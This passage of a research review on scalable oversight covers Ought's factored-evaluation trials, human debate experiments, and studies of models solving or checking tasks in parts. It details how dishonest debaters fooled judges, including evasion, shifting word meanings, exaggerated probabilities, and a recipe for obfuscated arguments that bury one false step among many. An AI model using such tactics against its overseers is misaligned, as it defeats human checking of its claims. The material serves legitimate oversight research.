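At depth 0, the judges caught every false claim only because they rejected almost every claim. Judges did better at depths 1 and 2, where they accepted more true claims and still caught nearly all the false ones. Depths 1 and 2 differ by only a claim or two, which Ought doesn't treat as significant. The experiment is therefore evidence that isolated judges can use quotes, but not that a second level of splitting helps them.

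In the best setting for depth 2, a step failed if any judge's estimate was below about 23%, which came close to giving every judge a veto. Judges were too trusting for a gentler rule to work well, since their average estimate was usually above 50% even for claims that the experts considered false. But the near-veto also rejected 58% of the true claims. If the steps of a true argument fail independently, about 19% of sound steps failed. At that rate, fewer than 2% of true arguments with 20 steps would pass.

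Ought chose the settings after seeing the data, so the first three rows are probably too favourable. With the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, nine false claims passed and half the true ones failed, which is not much better than chance. Ought calls the method "brittle in its current form".

### What the judges missed

Ought examined each error at this last setting. For eight of the nine false claims that passed, part of the explanation was that "judges overlooked the absence of key evidence". One claim was that a reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had reached the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited about its spread. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, and no subclaim connected the excitement to the politics.

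The expert who argued against the claim knew this but could reply only with quotes, and no quote can show that something is missing. The debate protocol of Li and colleagues has the same limitation. Ought suggests letting the opponent write its own claims.

Other false claims passed because the quotes lacked context. One claim was that a film is about high-school activists, and the quotes supporting it called the characters "rich kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, one of them a college graduate. The evidence for this was scattered over a review of perhaps 5,000 characters, and the opponent could quote only 200.

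Twelve true claims failed. In eight cases, mistakes by the experts who wrote the claims and built the arguments contributed substantially. Those mistakes were failures to find a good split. In six cases, the evidence was too indirect for a small tree. For example, one review praised a film by spending a paragraph describing the small humiliations its heroine endures. The paragraph as a whole is clearly positive, but no single sentence gives much evidence of the film's quality. A larger tree might capture this, but Ought didn't test one.

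Ought writes that it doesn't believe its results "apply to a broad set of claims". The experts were Ought employees who were told to choose claims that suited depth-2 arguments. Some judges saw several steps of the same argument, although Ought tried to avoid this and excluded people who reported it. Judges of main claims could also read up to 600 characters at depth 2, but only 400 at depth 1.

The design of *Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2025) could separate such causes more cleanly. It uses questions that require several facts in sequence. In separate tasks, participants answer the whole question, split it, answer ready-made parts, or combine answers they are given. A poor result on one task then points to a particular stage. But participants who answer a part still get all 10 to 20 paragraphs of the original material, so the design doesn't test context loss.

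Ought hoped to move on to depth-5 arguments and to claims about whole collections of books. Evans (2020) announced the results on an online forum in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. Wei Dai later commented there to ask whether this had been Ought's final update, since the results seemed inconclusive and no newer ones had appeared, but nobody answered.

### Debates between people

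Ought's judges had to check every step, whereas in a debate the opponent is supposed to find the faulty one. In *Writeup* (2020), Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe how they tested this at OpenAI. Two people who knew some physics debated a puzzle, one arguing for the correct answer and the other for a wrong one, and a judge who knew less had to pick the winner. One puzzle was whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. They wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

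Free-form debates didn't work reliably, even with clever and motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. The dishonest side could ignore a question, pretend not to understand it, or repeat its most persuasive point. The team responded by changing the rules, testing them and changing them again. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), list the failures and the remedies, including these:

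| What the dishonest side did | Rule change |
|---|---|
| Evaded questions and drew attention away from weak points | Both sides list claims and objections, and the next round is about only one of them |
| Made true claims that were misleading together | Each round includes the question of which answer the claims support |
| Changed what a word meant from round to round | The opponent may question a copy of the debater from an earlier round |
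| Kept returning to the same question to stall | A debater pays a few points to choose where the debate goes next |
| Overstated probabilities | Scores depend on how accurate the probabilities are, not on who wins more often |

The last rule is necessary because the dishonest side could otherwise win by exaggerating. Suppose a statement has a 98% chance of being true and the dishonest side says 99.99%. If the judge favours whichever side gave the actual outcome a higher probability, the dishonest side wins 98% of the time.

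The shifting meanings came up in a debate about an iceberg with air inside. The dishonest side argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water spills over. "The iceberg" can mean the ice alone, which displaces more, or the ice together with its air, which doesn't. The dishonest side used whichever meaning suited the step under attack. In a round of 250 characters, the honest side had little room to explain the switch.

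Questioning an earlier copy, which the team calls *cross-examination*, solves this because the copy doesn't know which step is under attack. It has to choose one meaning or contradict itself. Guan and colleagues use the same idea when they rewind an AI model to a saved state. People can't be copied, so the human debaters went back and replayed a debate when an answer to such a question was surprising.

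### How arguments with hidden flaws arose

The team had no remedy for arguments whose flaw nobody could find. In an early case, the question was how far water squirts from two pipes. Barnes was playing both sides and knew that, without friction, the two jets must reach equally far, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But an argument from Bernoulli's principle, that faster-moving fluid has lower pressure, led to the opposite conclusion. Barnes was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't find the mistake.

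Barnes and Christiano then found a general recipe for obfuscated arguments. A debater defending a false claim F chooses a statement A that has about a 50% chance of being true, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of the two is false (the second if A is true, the first if it isn't), and an opponent who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which. The debater can split each statement again in the same way. After ten levels of splitting, there are 1,024 final statements, only one of which is false.

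Barnes and Christiano thought that, for their physics questions, they could always construct such arguments in a form that a judge couldn't tell from an honest one. Honest arguments were also long and delicate. Two had around 30 statements each with less than half the tree written out, and a judge often had to be at least 99% sure to favour the honest side at a leaf. Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust an argument only if it is small enough for a search to find a single flaw, or robust enough that it fails only when it has many flaws. The later theorems about robustness and stability make this conclusion precise.

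The evidence for the problem is informal. In an interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety, Barnes said that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for this work, and said of obfuscated arguments that "we haven't robustly experimentally shown that you can in fact do this". The team had written a number of such arguments and looked them over, but hadn't systematically asked other experts to find the flaws. Neither of the two posts gives figures for how often judges picked the right answer under the final rules. The debates show that an honest debater can fail to locate an error, but not how often this happens.

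### Human judges in later studies

Later trials mostly let judges follow the entire debate, so they test whether an opponent helps, not whether people can judge a part in isolation. They usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that may be wrong. In a trial at New York University, the judges couldn't read the story the debate was about, and the debaters included half of the university's debate team. According to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, judges did significantly better with debate than with consultancy, and their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. The speaker adds that the result comes from only one kind of task.

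The results were worse on code. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a report from Google DeepMind, mentions a 2024 study with mostly negative findings, in which language models debated about code in front of judges who couldn't program. The judges may have known too little, since a person has to understand a leaf to settle it.

Prior beliefs are another difficulty. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) recruited people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. With debate, they were right 70.1% of the time, compared with 78.5% for AI judges that imitated people with such backgrounds and beliefs. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), which used ten scientific and technological discoveries that require expert knowledge, people corrected their judgments and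 the weaker models didn't, so trials with AI judges may not predict how people would do.

Some protocols, such as doubly-efficient debate, also require someone to know which steps of an argument depend on which others. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025), 80 people answered questions about how the steps in an AI model's written reasoning influence each other. They picked the right answer from four options 29% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. They were still spending about 43 seconds on each question near the end, so the low score wasn't due to fatigue. People without help would therefore be a poor choice for selecting the context of a local check.

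### The argument from human organizations

In 2022, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that small trials were hardly necessary, because companies have been trying to split up mental work for centuries and mostly do it badly. He expects a business owner who knows what a contract should achieve to write a worse one with a lawyer than they would alone if they were also an expert in law. The same happens with a product designer and a programmer. Nobody has a general solution to this problem, even though one would be worth a lot of money.

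Some work splits well, as assembly lines show, but a scheme that supervises AI by splitting everything has to split every subproblem too. Wentworth points out that one subproblem that people can't split may be enough to make the scheme fail. An engineer who agreed described ten-person teams where everyone had to keep explaining things to everyone else, because the best solution to a laser problem might be a different algorithm. In the theorems' terms, such projects have high treewidth.

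Wentworth also expects very large trees to spread persuasive errors. Suppose one worker far down ignores the question and replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the message is convincing, the worker above passes it on. Even if everyone means well, with enough workers the messages that reach the top will be the most convincing ones, whether or not they are true.

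Several people replied that companies are a poor model because employees compete for money and status. Economists attribute much of the waste in organizations to such conflicts of interest, which copies of a single AI system needn't have. Wentworth answered that start-ups of about 20 committed people also have plenty of coordination problems. A supporter gave an example from a shared house during the pandemic. The housemates trusted each other but spent hours every week negotiating rules, until they put a price on infection risk and let everyone decide for themselves. They had lacked information about what each activity was worth to the others.

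Another reply is that an AI system has to learn an elaborate procedure only once, and then every copy can follow it, whereas a company has to train each employee. Wentworth accepted this but added that if so much depends on the procedure, researchers should be testing procedures on people now.

The reply most relevant to the experiments is that the relay was too small for its failure to reveal much about amplification. After 100 rounds of amplification with two subquestions per person, the tree would correspond to about 2^100 workers, more than 10^30. That many workers could use methods that are useless to a group of ten, such as trying every possible split. Before the relay began, one defender had predicted that a long problem would take a relay more than 50 times as long as it would take one person. Wentworth objected that bureaucracies usually get worse as they grow, and that one could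 defend any failing method by hoping that it improves at an enormous size.

If a failure with ten people is weak evidence about 2^100 workers, then a success would be too, so the reply removes a possible source of support as well as an objection. The companies in Wentworth's examples were also producing something, while a reviewer only has to check it, which the certificate theorems show can be much easier. But the business owner who can't write a good contract may not recognise a bad one either.

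### Conditions that these trials leave open

None of these trials had isolated judges evaluate an argument with more than two levels, so we don't know how fast human errors grow with depth. Ought collected at least four judgments for each step and found that judges disagreed widely, but it didn't measure how often they made the same mistake, so we can't calculate how much extra judges would help. The trials also didn't test whether people can pass on conditional answers, such as "correct if the limit is in seconds". An exact split needs such answers when its parts share facts.

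The trials also provide no evidence about robust judgments. Ought's rule that every step must pass is the most fragile way to combine judgments. The debate protocol of Li and colleagues would reject an argument with many subclaims that must all pass, even if judges never made a mistake. Testing the case that the theorems favour would require questions with many separate pieces of evidence, most of which support the right answer, and isolated judges who each see one piece.

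## Experiments in which AI models solved tasks in parts

Language models can work through far more small tasks in a row than the players in Ought's relay, so researchers have used them to test much longer chains and measure how errors grow. When a model solves a task in parts and gets a wrong answer, either the split was bad or the model made a mistake while carrying out a good one. In many of the experiments, researchers gave the model a good split, so any wrong answers came from mistakes in carrying it out.

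### Early experiments with small trees

In the 2018 amplification experiments, models learned to solve the five toy problems without seeing correct answers to the full problems, using splits supplied by a hand-written algorithm. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu et al., OpenAI, 2021) applied recursion to novels. A version of GPT-3 summarised short passages, then summarised the summaries, until one summary covered the whole book. People could therefore rate a single step without reading the book. The final summaries covered many of the main events but often read like lists of them. Later models could take in a whole novel at once, but recursive summaries are still common in AI agents, which condense their own history when it grows too long.

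The research group EleutherAI tested GPT-3 on nested arithmetic such as (9 + (1 − 3) × 7) × 6. Without writing out steps, GPT-3 was right 15% of the time with one level of nesting and 2% with three. When it wrote out the steps from the innermost bracket outwards, it was right 66%, 39% and 17% of the time for one, two and three levels. If every level had the same 66% chance of success, the last two figures would be 44% and 29%. They were lower because the steps got harder in larger problems, where each step rewrites a longer expression. Writing out steps didn't help with word problems, where each step needed an idea as well as a calculation. GPT-3 got 21–22% of those right, and guessing would have got 20%.

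In 2023, Radhakrishnan and colleagues had models answer subquestions in separate contexts. They found that the final answer then depended more on the written reasoning than when a model did all its reasoning in one context, but that accuracy was somewhat lower. Dziri and colleagues found the same year that models that could multiply small numbers failed almost completely on larger ones, often because they had matched patterns from their training instead of following a procedure. Both studies predate models trained to reason at length before they answer, which are now standard.

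### A million moves without an error

The Towers of Hanoi puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks this takes at least 2^D − 1 moves. In mid-2025, leading models could usually solve the puzzle with five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero with slightly more disks. A few months later, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) described a system called MAKER that solved it with 20 disks, making all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

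Each move was the work of fresh calls to gpt-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before answering. A call received the rules, the positions of all the disks, the previous move and this strategy:

- If the previous move did not move the smallest disk, move it one peg clockwise.
- If it did, make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is.

The model replied with the next move and the resulting positions, which the system passed on to the next call.

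For every move, the system collected answers until one of them was k votes ahead of every other. Suppose each answer is right with probability p and, as the worst case, all wrong answers agree with each other. The correct answer then wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

If one answer in 1,000 is wrong, requiring a lead of two votes results in a wrong move about once in a million moves, and the whole run succeeds 35% of the time. Requiring a lead of three reduces wrong moves to about one in a billion, and the run succeeds 99.9% of the time. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three.

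Before counting answers, the system also discarded suspicious ones, meaning any that were longer than 750 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) or in the wrong format. Very long answers were wrong about 10% of the time, and in many of them the model was reasoning in circles. Because these answers were rare, discarding them had little effect on the average error rate, but it did more to reduce errors that coincided. If errors were independent, the first two votes would both be wrong on only one or two of the million moves. This happened far more often when the researchers accepted long answers and repaired formatting mistakes.

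Move 10,241 still took 18 votes. In the wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues print, the model reads the third peg from the wrong end and mistakes its bottom disk, number 14, for the top one. Asking the same question again doesn't remove the cause of such an error, so they suggest rephrasing the question between votes.

The expected cost of a run is approximately

c · s · k / (v(2p − 1)),

where c is the cost of one answer, s the number of steps and v the share of answers that the system doesn't discard. Each vote increases the correct answer's lead by 2p − 1 on average, so a lead of k takes about k/(2p − 1) votes. The required k grows only with the logarithm of s, so a task twice as long costs little more than twice as much. If each call makes m moves instead of one, the cost also grows by a factor of 1/p^(m−1), because fewer answers get the whole sequence right. For p = 99%, this factor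 is 2.7 for 100 moves per call and about 23,000 for 1,000.

### What a known exact split contributes

Meyerson and colleagues point out that an ordinary computer program can solve the puzzle. They chose the puzzle to test whether models can carry out a plan, and they included the plan in every prompt. This made three things possible that would not be possible in a review of the shop's software.

The list of disk positions contains everything about earlier moves that is needed to choose later ones, so no context is lost between calls. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) shows that voting could not make up for such a loss. If one handoff in 100,000 dropped a necessary fact, the run would succeed about once in 36,000 attempts, however reliable the votes were. Every move also has a single correct answer, so a program can compare votes by checking whether they are identical, whereas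 two good reviews of the same function would rarely match word for word. Because the strategy determines the right answer in every position, the researchers could measure p on a random sample of moves and choose k before paying for the full run.

The experiment shows that a weak model can carry out an exact decomposition very reliably. It provides no evidence for the finding hypothesis, because the researchers supplied the decomposition. They call the automatic discovery of good splits an open question.

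### Why accuracy falls during a long task

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, also supplied the plan, but had one model carry it out in a single long conversation. The model received a dictionary that gave each of 100 common words a whole number between −99 and 99. Each turn named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

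Almost all the models got the first turn right. But without writing out any reasoning, the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting all of the first 15 turns right. A model that was 99% accurate on each turn would have an 86% chance. The models were nearly perfect when they only looked up numbers or only added pairs of numbers, but they failed when they had to do both and keep track of the total.

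Accuracy per turn fell as the conversation went on. Sinha and colleagues tested whether this was because long conversations are harder to process, whatever they contain, or because a model that sees its own mistakes makes more of them. They rewrote the model's earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. Both explanations were partly right. The largest models were still almost perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors, but they did worse when it had more. Language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with another one.

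Models trained to reason before answering didn't have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 was the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. They could also do many more steps in one turn. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, while the large models that answered without reasoning could add up no more than about six. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

Deleting old turns also helped the models without such training. This is a form of splitting because each turn then has a fresh, short context, as in MAKER. It works here because the running total contains everything the next turn needs. Majority voting barely helped, possibly because answers based on the same long, error-filled history tend to be wrong together.

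The task is artificial, but similar failures occur in more realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues read published records of failed attempts at three agent benchmarks and judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures resembled this pattern, for example when an agent kept repeating an unsuccessful search. They warn that these judgments are subjective.

### Whether the failure rate is constant

The simplest alternative to a rising error rate is a constant one. METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, had timed people on 170 tasks, mostly in software and research, and recorded how often AI agents succeeded at the same tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that each agent has a fixed chance of failing for every minute the task would take a person. The agent's success rate would then halve each time the task length increased by a fixed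 amount, called the half-life. An agent that succeeds at half of all one-hour tasks would succeed at a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour tasks.

If an agent fails at a constant rate as tasks get longer, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 32%, of the length at which it succeeds half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's data, these lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 25%. Ord considered this close enough to the prediction, given the noise in the data. A constant failure rate would suggest that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents rarely recover from a mistake.

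Later analyses found that success falls more slowly with task length than it would if the failure rate were constant. Ord withdrew the constant-rate hypothesis in 2026 and concluded that the failure rate probably declines during a task. But Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that this conclusion doesn't follow from such data, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, a possibility Ord had already raised in a footnote. Suppose half of all one-hour tasks have a 90% success rate and the other half 30%, which average 60%. If the failure rate within each task is constant, the success rates for two-hour tasks are 81% and 9%, which average 45%. Someone who sees only the averages would expect 36% (60% squared) and wrongly conclude that agents fail less often in the second hour.

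Repeated attempts at the same tasks can show that an agent finds some tasks easier than others, because it tends to succeed on the same ones each time. When Zhao used METR's repeated attempts to correct for these differences in difficulty, the evidence for a declining rate disappeared, and for several leading models the rate seemed to rise instead. But this analysis assumes that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as easy as a one-hour task.

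Zhao tested that assumption on chains of small calculations. Each step multiplied the previous result by one number and added another, with the numbers taken from lists in the prompt. The first 24 steps of each 48-step problem were identical to a 24-step problem. In one experiment, Qwen3-8B got these 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts at the short version and 573 of 800 at the long one. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, did 31.5 percentage points worse on the first 48 steps when the problem had 96. The longer problems came with longer lists of numbers, which was the main cause of the drop for Qwen3-8B and accounted for about half of it for gpt-oss-20b.

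When Zhao gave the first model steps 25 to 48 as a new problem, starting from the correct intermediate result, its error rate fell back to its level on short problems. Splitting therefore prevented the additional errors, but someone had to supply the correct intermediate result.

The product rule can thus be too optimistic about long unsplit work if it uses the same error rate for every step. In an experiment with ledgers, Anchan and Sen found that the rule does better when the error rate can depend on the length of the context.

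### The cost of attention and the cost of handoffs

In the experiment, gpt-oss-20b had to track the balance of ledgers with up to 100 transactions each. Some transactions cancelled an earlier one or released money it had put on hold, and identified that earlier transaction only by a code. The model therefore needed facts from as far back as twelve transactions.

When one agent processed the whole ledger, its failure rate per transaction rose from 2.7% with fewer than 2,000 tokens of context to 71% with more than 36,000. The split version used a new agent for every five transactions. Each agent wrote the next one a note listing the balance, the open holds and the amounts of the last twelve transactions.

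Anchan and Sen measured how context length and handoffs affect accuracy. They then multiplied the success rates of the individual steps to predict how often each version would succeed. The table gives the share of 100 ledgers in which every note passed on the balance correctly and every transaction was right. It excludes percentage fees because an earlier mistake automatically makes them wrong.

| Transactions | One agent, predicted | One agent, observed | Split, predicted | Split, observed |
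|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 50% | 61% | 69% |
| 50 | 1% | 6% | 27% | 24% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 11% |

The single agent did slightly better than predicted on the two shorter ledgers, which would happen if its mistakes cluster on difficult ledgers. Otherwise, the assumption that mistakes are independent is a good approximation. Splitting improved the results at every length, but without voting or checks, nine out of ten of the longest ledgers still contained a mistake.

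Their model also gives the point at which splitting becomes worthwhile. Suppose every token of context raises a step's failure rate by λ, every step adds a tokens, and every handoff adds a note of n tokens and causes a failure with probability h. For small failure rates and one step per agent, splitting wins when the number of steps exceeds

2(h + λn) / (λa).

In an example by Anchan and Sen, each step adds 400 tokens, each note has 300, λ is 0.000005 and h is 2%. Splitting then helps from 22 steps onwards. If a longer context did no harm, λ would be zero and splitting would never help. For the ledgers, they predicted that splitting would start to help at about ten transactions with five-step agents, but they didn't test any ledger short enough to confirm this.

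### Splits that the model chooses

People designed the split in all these experiments except the one on subquestions. In *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025), the model decides how to split the task. The system stores a long text outside the model's context and tells the model only the text's length and how to access it. The model then writes programs that search the text, cut it into pieces and send questions about the pieces to further models. Those models can split their own pieces again, up to a set number of levels.

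They tested GPT-5, with the cheaper GPT-5-mini answering the questions about pieces, on four kinds of task. The scores are out of 100.

| Levels of calls allowed | Search in 1,000 documents | Questions about code | Counting categories in a text | Finding matching pairs in a text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone, with the text in its context | 0 | 24 | 44 | 0.1 |
| 0 (programs only) | 88 | 58 | 36 | 43.9 |
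| 1 | 91.3 | 62 | 56 | 58 |
| 2 | 92 | 66 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| 3 | 92 | 58 | 58 | 76 |

For searching documents and answering questions about code, most of the improvement came from storing the text outside the model's context and searching it with programs, even without delegating any questions. GPT-5 alone scored so low partly because many of these texts didn't fit into its context. The texts for finding pairs did fit, but that task requires comparing nearly every entry with every other, and each further level of calls improved the results. The average cost of a question rose from $0.16 to $0.39. Another model, Qwen3-Coder, answered 66% of the questions about code correctly without delegating and 56% with one level of calls.

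*Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), a small reproduction with other models and only 20 questions per condition, had less success with deeper recursion. One level of calls raised DeepSeek v3.2's score on the counting task from 0% to 42.1%, but with two levels, models made endless further calls and lost the required format. On a simple search for one phrase, recursion reduced accuracy from 100% to 70% and increased the time per question from 3.6 to 344.5 seconds. The models could already do this search without recursion, so their failure was in splitting the task.

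In a preliminary experiment on multiplication, Meyerson and colleagues also let the model choose how to split the problem. One group of agents proposed ways to split it into two simpler problems, a second group voted on the proposals, and others solved the parts and combined the results. With enough votes, the system multiplied five-digit numbers perfectly and six-digit numbers correctly about 95% of the time. Finding the split was probably easy because multiplication has a well-known method that appears many times in the model's training data.

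*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) proves that every computable problem has a recursive decomposition that needs exponentially less context than solving it in one piece. For example, what a computer's memory cell contains after a million steps depends on what a few cells contained one step earlier. Finding the contents of those cells is the same kind of problem, and each question can be stated with only a cell number and a step number. But asking all the questions separately could take an astronomical number of calls. The proof also assumes that a program for solving the problem exists, and nobody has a program for deciding whether a software change is safe.

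### Split and unsplit work at equal cost

A team of agents usually produces more text than a single agent, so it may do better only because it does more work. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave single agents and teams the same number of reasoning tokens to answer questions that required several facts in sequence. With 500 tokens, a single agent answered 39.0% of questions correctly on average, compared with 37.6% for a chain of agents that worked on successive steps and 34.2% for a team whose agents worked on separate subtasks. With only 100 tokens, the teams did better than the single agent, but that was too few tokens for either to reason usefully.

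Tran and Kiela explain the result with a theorem from information theory. Let Y be the right answer, C everything a single agent sees and M the messages that agents in a team compute from C. Then I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M), where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A summary can't contain more information about the answer than the text it summarises. The theorem gives a single agent an advantage only if that agent makes full use of its context, and the agents in the ledger experiment didn't.

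Other comparisons had mostly similar results. *PACE* (2026) combines 474 comparisons from eight studies between teams of agents and a single model that could draw several answers or use an equal budget. The teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average. They did better in a few situations, including tasks that divide into parallel parts, such as looking up separate financial facts, and workflows that experts had designed with external checks. In *WybeCoder* (2026), where models wrote programs and proofs of the programs' correctness, splitting the proof into subgoals improved Gemini 3's performance but worsened that of Claude 4.5 and GPT-5.

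With a more recent model, splitting mainly saved time. *RoboTeam* (2026) had gpt-6.1-sol control groups of robot arms, either as one agent or as a team organised in one of three ways. All four versions completed between 27 and 29 tasks, and their individual actions failed at similar rates. On the median task, each team needed only about 38% to 43% of the single agent's time. Two of the teams used nearly twice as many tokens as the third, which added agents only when there was work to share.

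Anchan and Sen report a comparison that separates bad splits from bad execution particularly well. It comes from an audit by Jwalapuram and colleagues, who tested models on calculations about many investors' transactions, buried in long tables of prices. GPT-5 scored 57.0 when it answered the whole question several times and took the most common answer. Systems that generate a team of agents automatically added at most 6.6 points, at two to five times the cost. With an expert's split, which gave each investor separate agents for finding and calculating the numbers, GPT-5 scored 96.5 at a cost only 16% higher. GPT-5 could therefore carry out a good split, but the automatic systems hadn't found one. The older GPT-4o scored 22.1 without the expert's split and 22.6 with it, because it made too many mistakes even on the small parts.

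## Experiments in which AI models checked work in parts

A finished text already has parts that can be checked, such as the facts in a biography or the steps in a proof. Since 2023, researchers have had language models split texts into such parts, judge each part and combine the results. They have compared the verdicts with those of people and of models that read the whole text at once.

### Scoring a biography fact by fact

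Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, wanted to measure how accurate AI-written biographies are. Their method has three steps:

1. A language model splits the biography into *atomic facts*, short sentences with one piece of information each.
2. For each fact, a checker looks up passages in Wikipedia and decides whether they support it.
3. The score is the share of facts that Wikipedia supports.

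Whole sentences would be too coarse. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of them mixed supported and unsupported facts.

At first people did the checking, at a cost of about $4 per biography, and ChatGPT scored 58.3%. Min and colleagues then tried automatic checkers. One that used a small Llama model gave almost the same score, 58.7%, because its mistakes went in both directions and cancelled out. A checker based on ChatGPT itself was better at judging individual facts, but it gave a score of 65.1% because most of its mistakes were unsupported facts that it accepted. An average can therefore be accurate even when many leaf judgments are wrong, but mistakes don't cancel under a rule that requires every leaf to be true.

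The score gives every fact equal weight, so a wrong birth date counts as much as a wrong profession. It also ignores omissions. Min and colleagues cite a biography of Mary I of England whose facts are nearly all correct but that omits how she returned to the line of succession after her father excluded her.

The score also depends on the splitting method, as *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) points out. For example, "She was a medallist at the European Athletics Championships in 1986" can be treated as one fact or three. If only the year is wrong and the text contains nine other facts, all correct, the text scores 90% when the sentence counts as one fact and 92% when it counts as three.

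### When splitting improves the verdict

Other systems must give a yes/no verdict, so they accept a claim only if the evidence supports all its parts. *MiniCheck* (2024) tested this rule with GPT-4 as the checker. Accuracy barely changed, but the cost rose two- to fourfold.

Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, tried to explain why some researchers find that splitting helps and others find that it hurts. They paired several splitting methods with several checkers. FActScore's method produces many small facts, while the later VeriScore method extracts fewer statements, and only verifiable ones. The table gives the average of a checker's accuracy on supported texts and its accuracy on unsupported texts, so guessing would score 50%.

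| Text and checker | Unsplit | VeriScore's split | FActScore's split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia claims, AlignScore | 54.8% | 52.2% | 56.9% |
| Wikipedia claims, MiniCheck | 80.0% | 74.7% | 71.1% |
| ChatGPT answers, MiniCheck | 56.8% | 59.0% | 56.3% |
| ChatGPT answers, GPT-4o-mini | 65.3% | 67.3% | 57.9% |

Splitting claims into parts raised scores by about two points in some cases and lowered them by up to nine in others. The losses were largest where the checker was already good at judging the whole claim.

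Hu and colleagues describe this as a trade-off. Let A(k) be a checker's accuracy on a text of complexity k, and e the chance that it retrieves misleading evidence. Without splitting, it succeeds with probability A(k)(1 − e). Splitting reduces the complexity to some lower value k′, but the split itself goes wrong with probability E_d, and the risk of bad evidence accumulates over the parts to E_r. The checker then succeeds with probability

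A(k′)(1 − E_d)(1 − E_r).

Suppose e and E_d are each 5% and E_r is 10%. If splitting raises a weak checker's accuracy from 65% to 85%, its success rate rises from 62% to 73%. If a strong checker improves only from 90% to 95%, its success rate falls from 86% to 81%. Hu and colleagues did not measure the two kinds of error separately, so the formula explains the direction of the effect but can't predict its size.

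The researchers varied the number of parts. For a single statement, the checker's F1 score, which reflects both false alarms and misses, fell from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine parts. For texts of nine statements, the score rose from 0.62 to 0.73 with six parts, then fell back to 0.62 with nine. The best number of parts was never larger than the number of statements in the text.

### How much of the error comes from the split

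Hu and colleagues read cases in which the checker was right about the whole text but wrong after splitting. Some splits left out an important detail or a logical link, such as a "because" between two facts. Others contained vague references like "this event", broke simple facts into redundant fragments, or changed the meaning. FActScore's method mostly produced too many fragments, and VeriScore's tended to leave things out. When a model reviewed FActScore's splits and corrected these errors, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on ChatGPT answers rose from 57.9% to 67.0%, slightly higher than its accuracy without splitting.

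*WiCE* (2023) reports similar faults. In a hand check of 30 automatic splits, 17% lacked an intermediate clause and 13% divided the claim too far. But a faulty split doesn't always lead to a wrong verdict, and most wrong verdicts have other causes. For *Recon, Answer, Verify* (2025), three annotators traced the errors of a system that splits claims into questions. They attributed 14% to the questions, 24% to the answers and 3% to the final step of combining the answers. In the remaining 59%, the evidence was insufficient. *Peerify* (2026) tests whether AI models can verify claims from peer reviews, and analyzes 150 cases in which a model failed to confirm a true claim. In 55% the model had the right passage but was too strict, for instance because the passage didn't repeat an exact number. In 36% it hadn't found the passage.

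In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) measured how such problems affect the final verdict. They split 399 rumours from Twitter into 1,169 subclaims. People judged each subclaim and marked the sentences in news articles that settled it. The language model Qwen3-14B then judged the whole rumours with different kinds of help.

| What the model received with the rumour | F1 score |
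|---|---|
| All the evidence, no subclaims | 0.564 |
| Subclaims with correct verdicts, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.587 |
| Subclaims with correct verdicts, each with its own evidence | 0.627 |
| Subclaims with their own evidence but no verdicts | 0.549 |
| Subclaims with a model's verdicts, each with its own evidence | 0.596 |
| Subclaims with a model's verdicts, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.434 |

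Splitting clearly helped only when each part came with the right evidence, which people had selected in this experiment. In the last row, where the setup is closest to an automatic system, the model did much worse than without a split.

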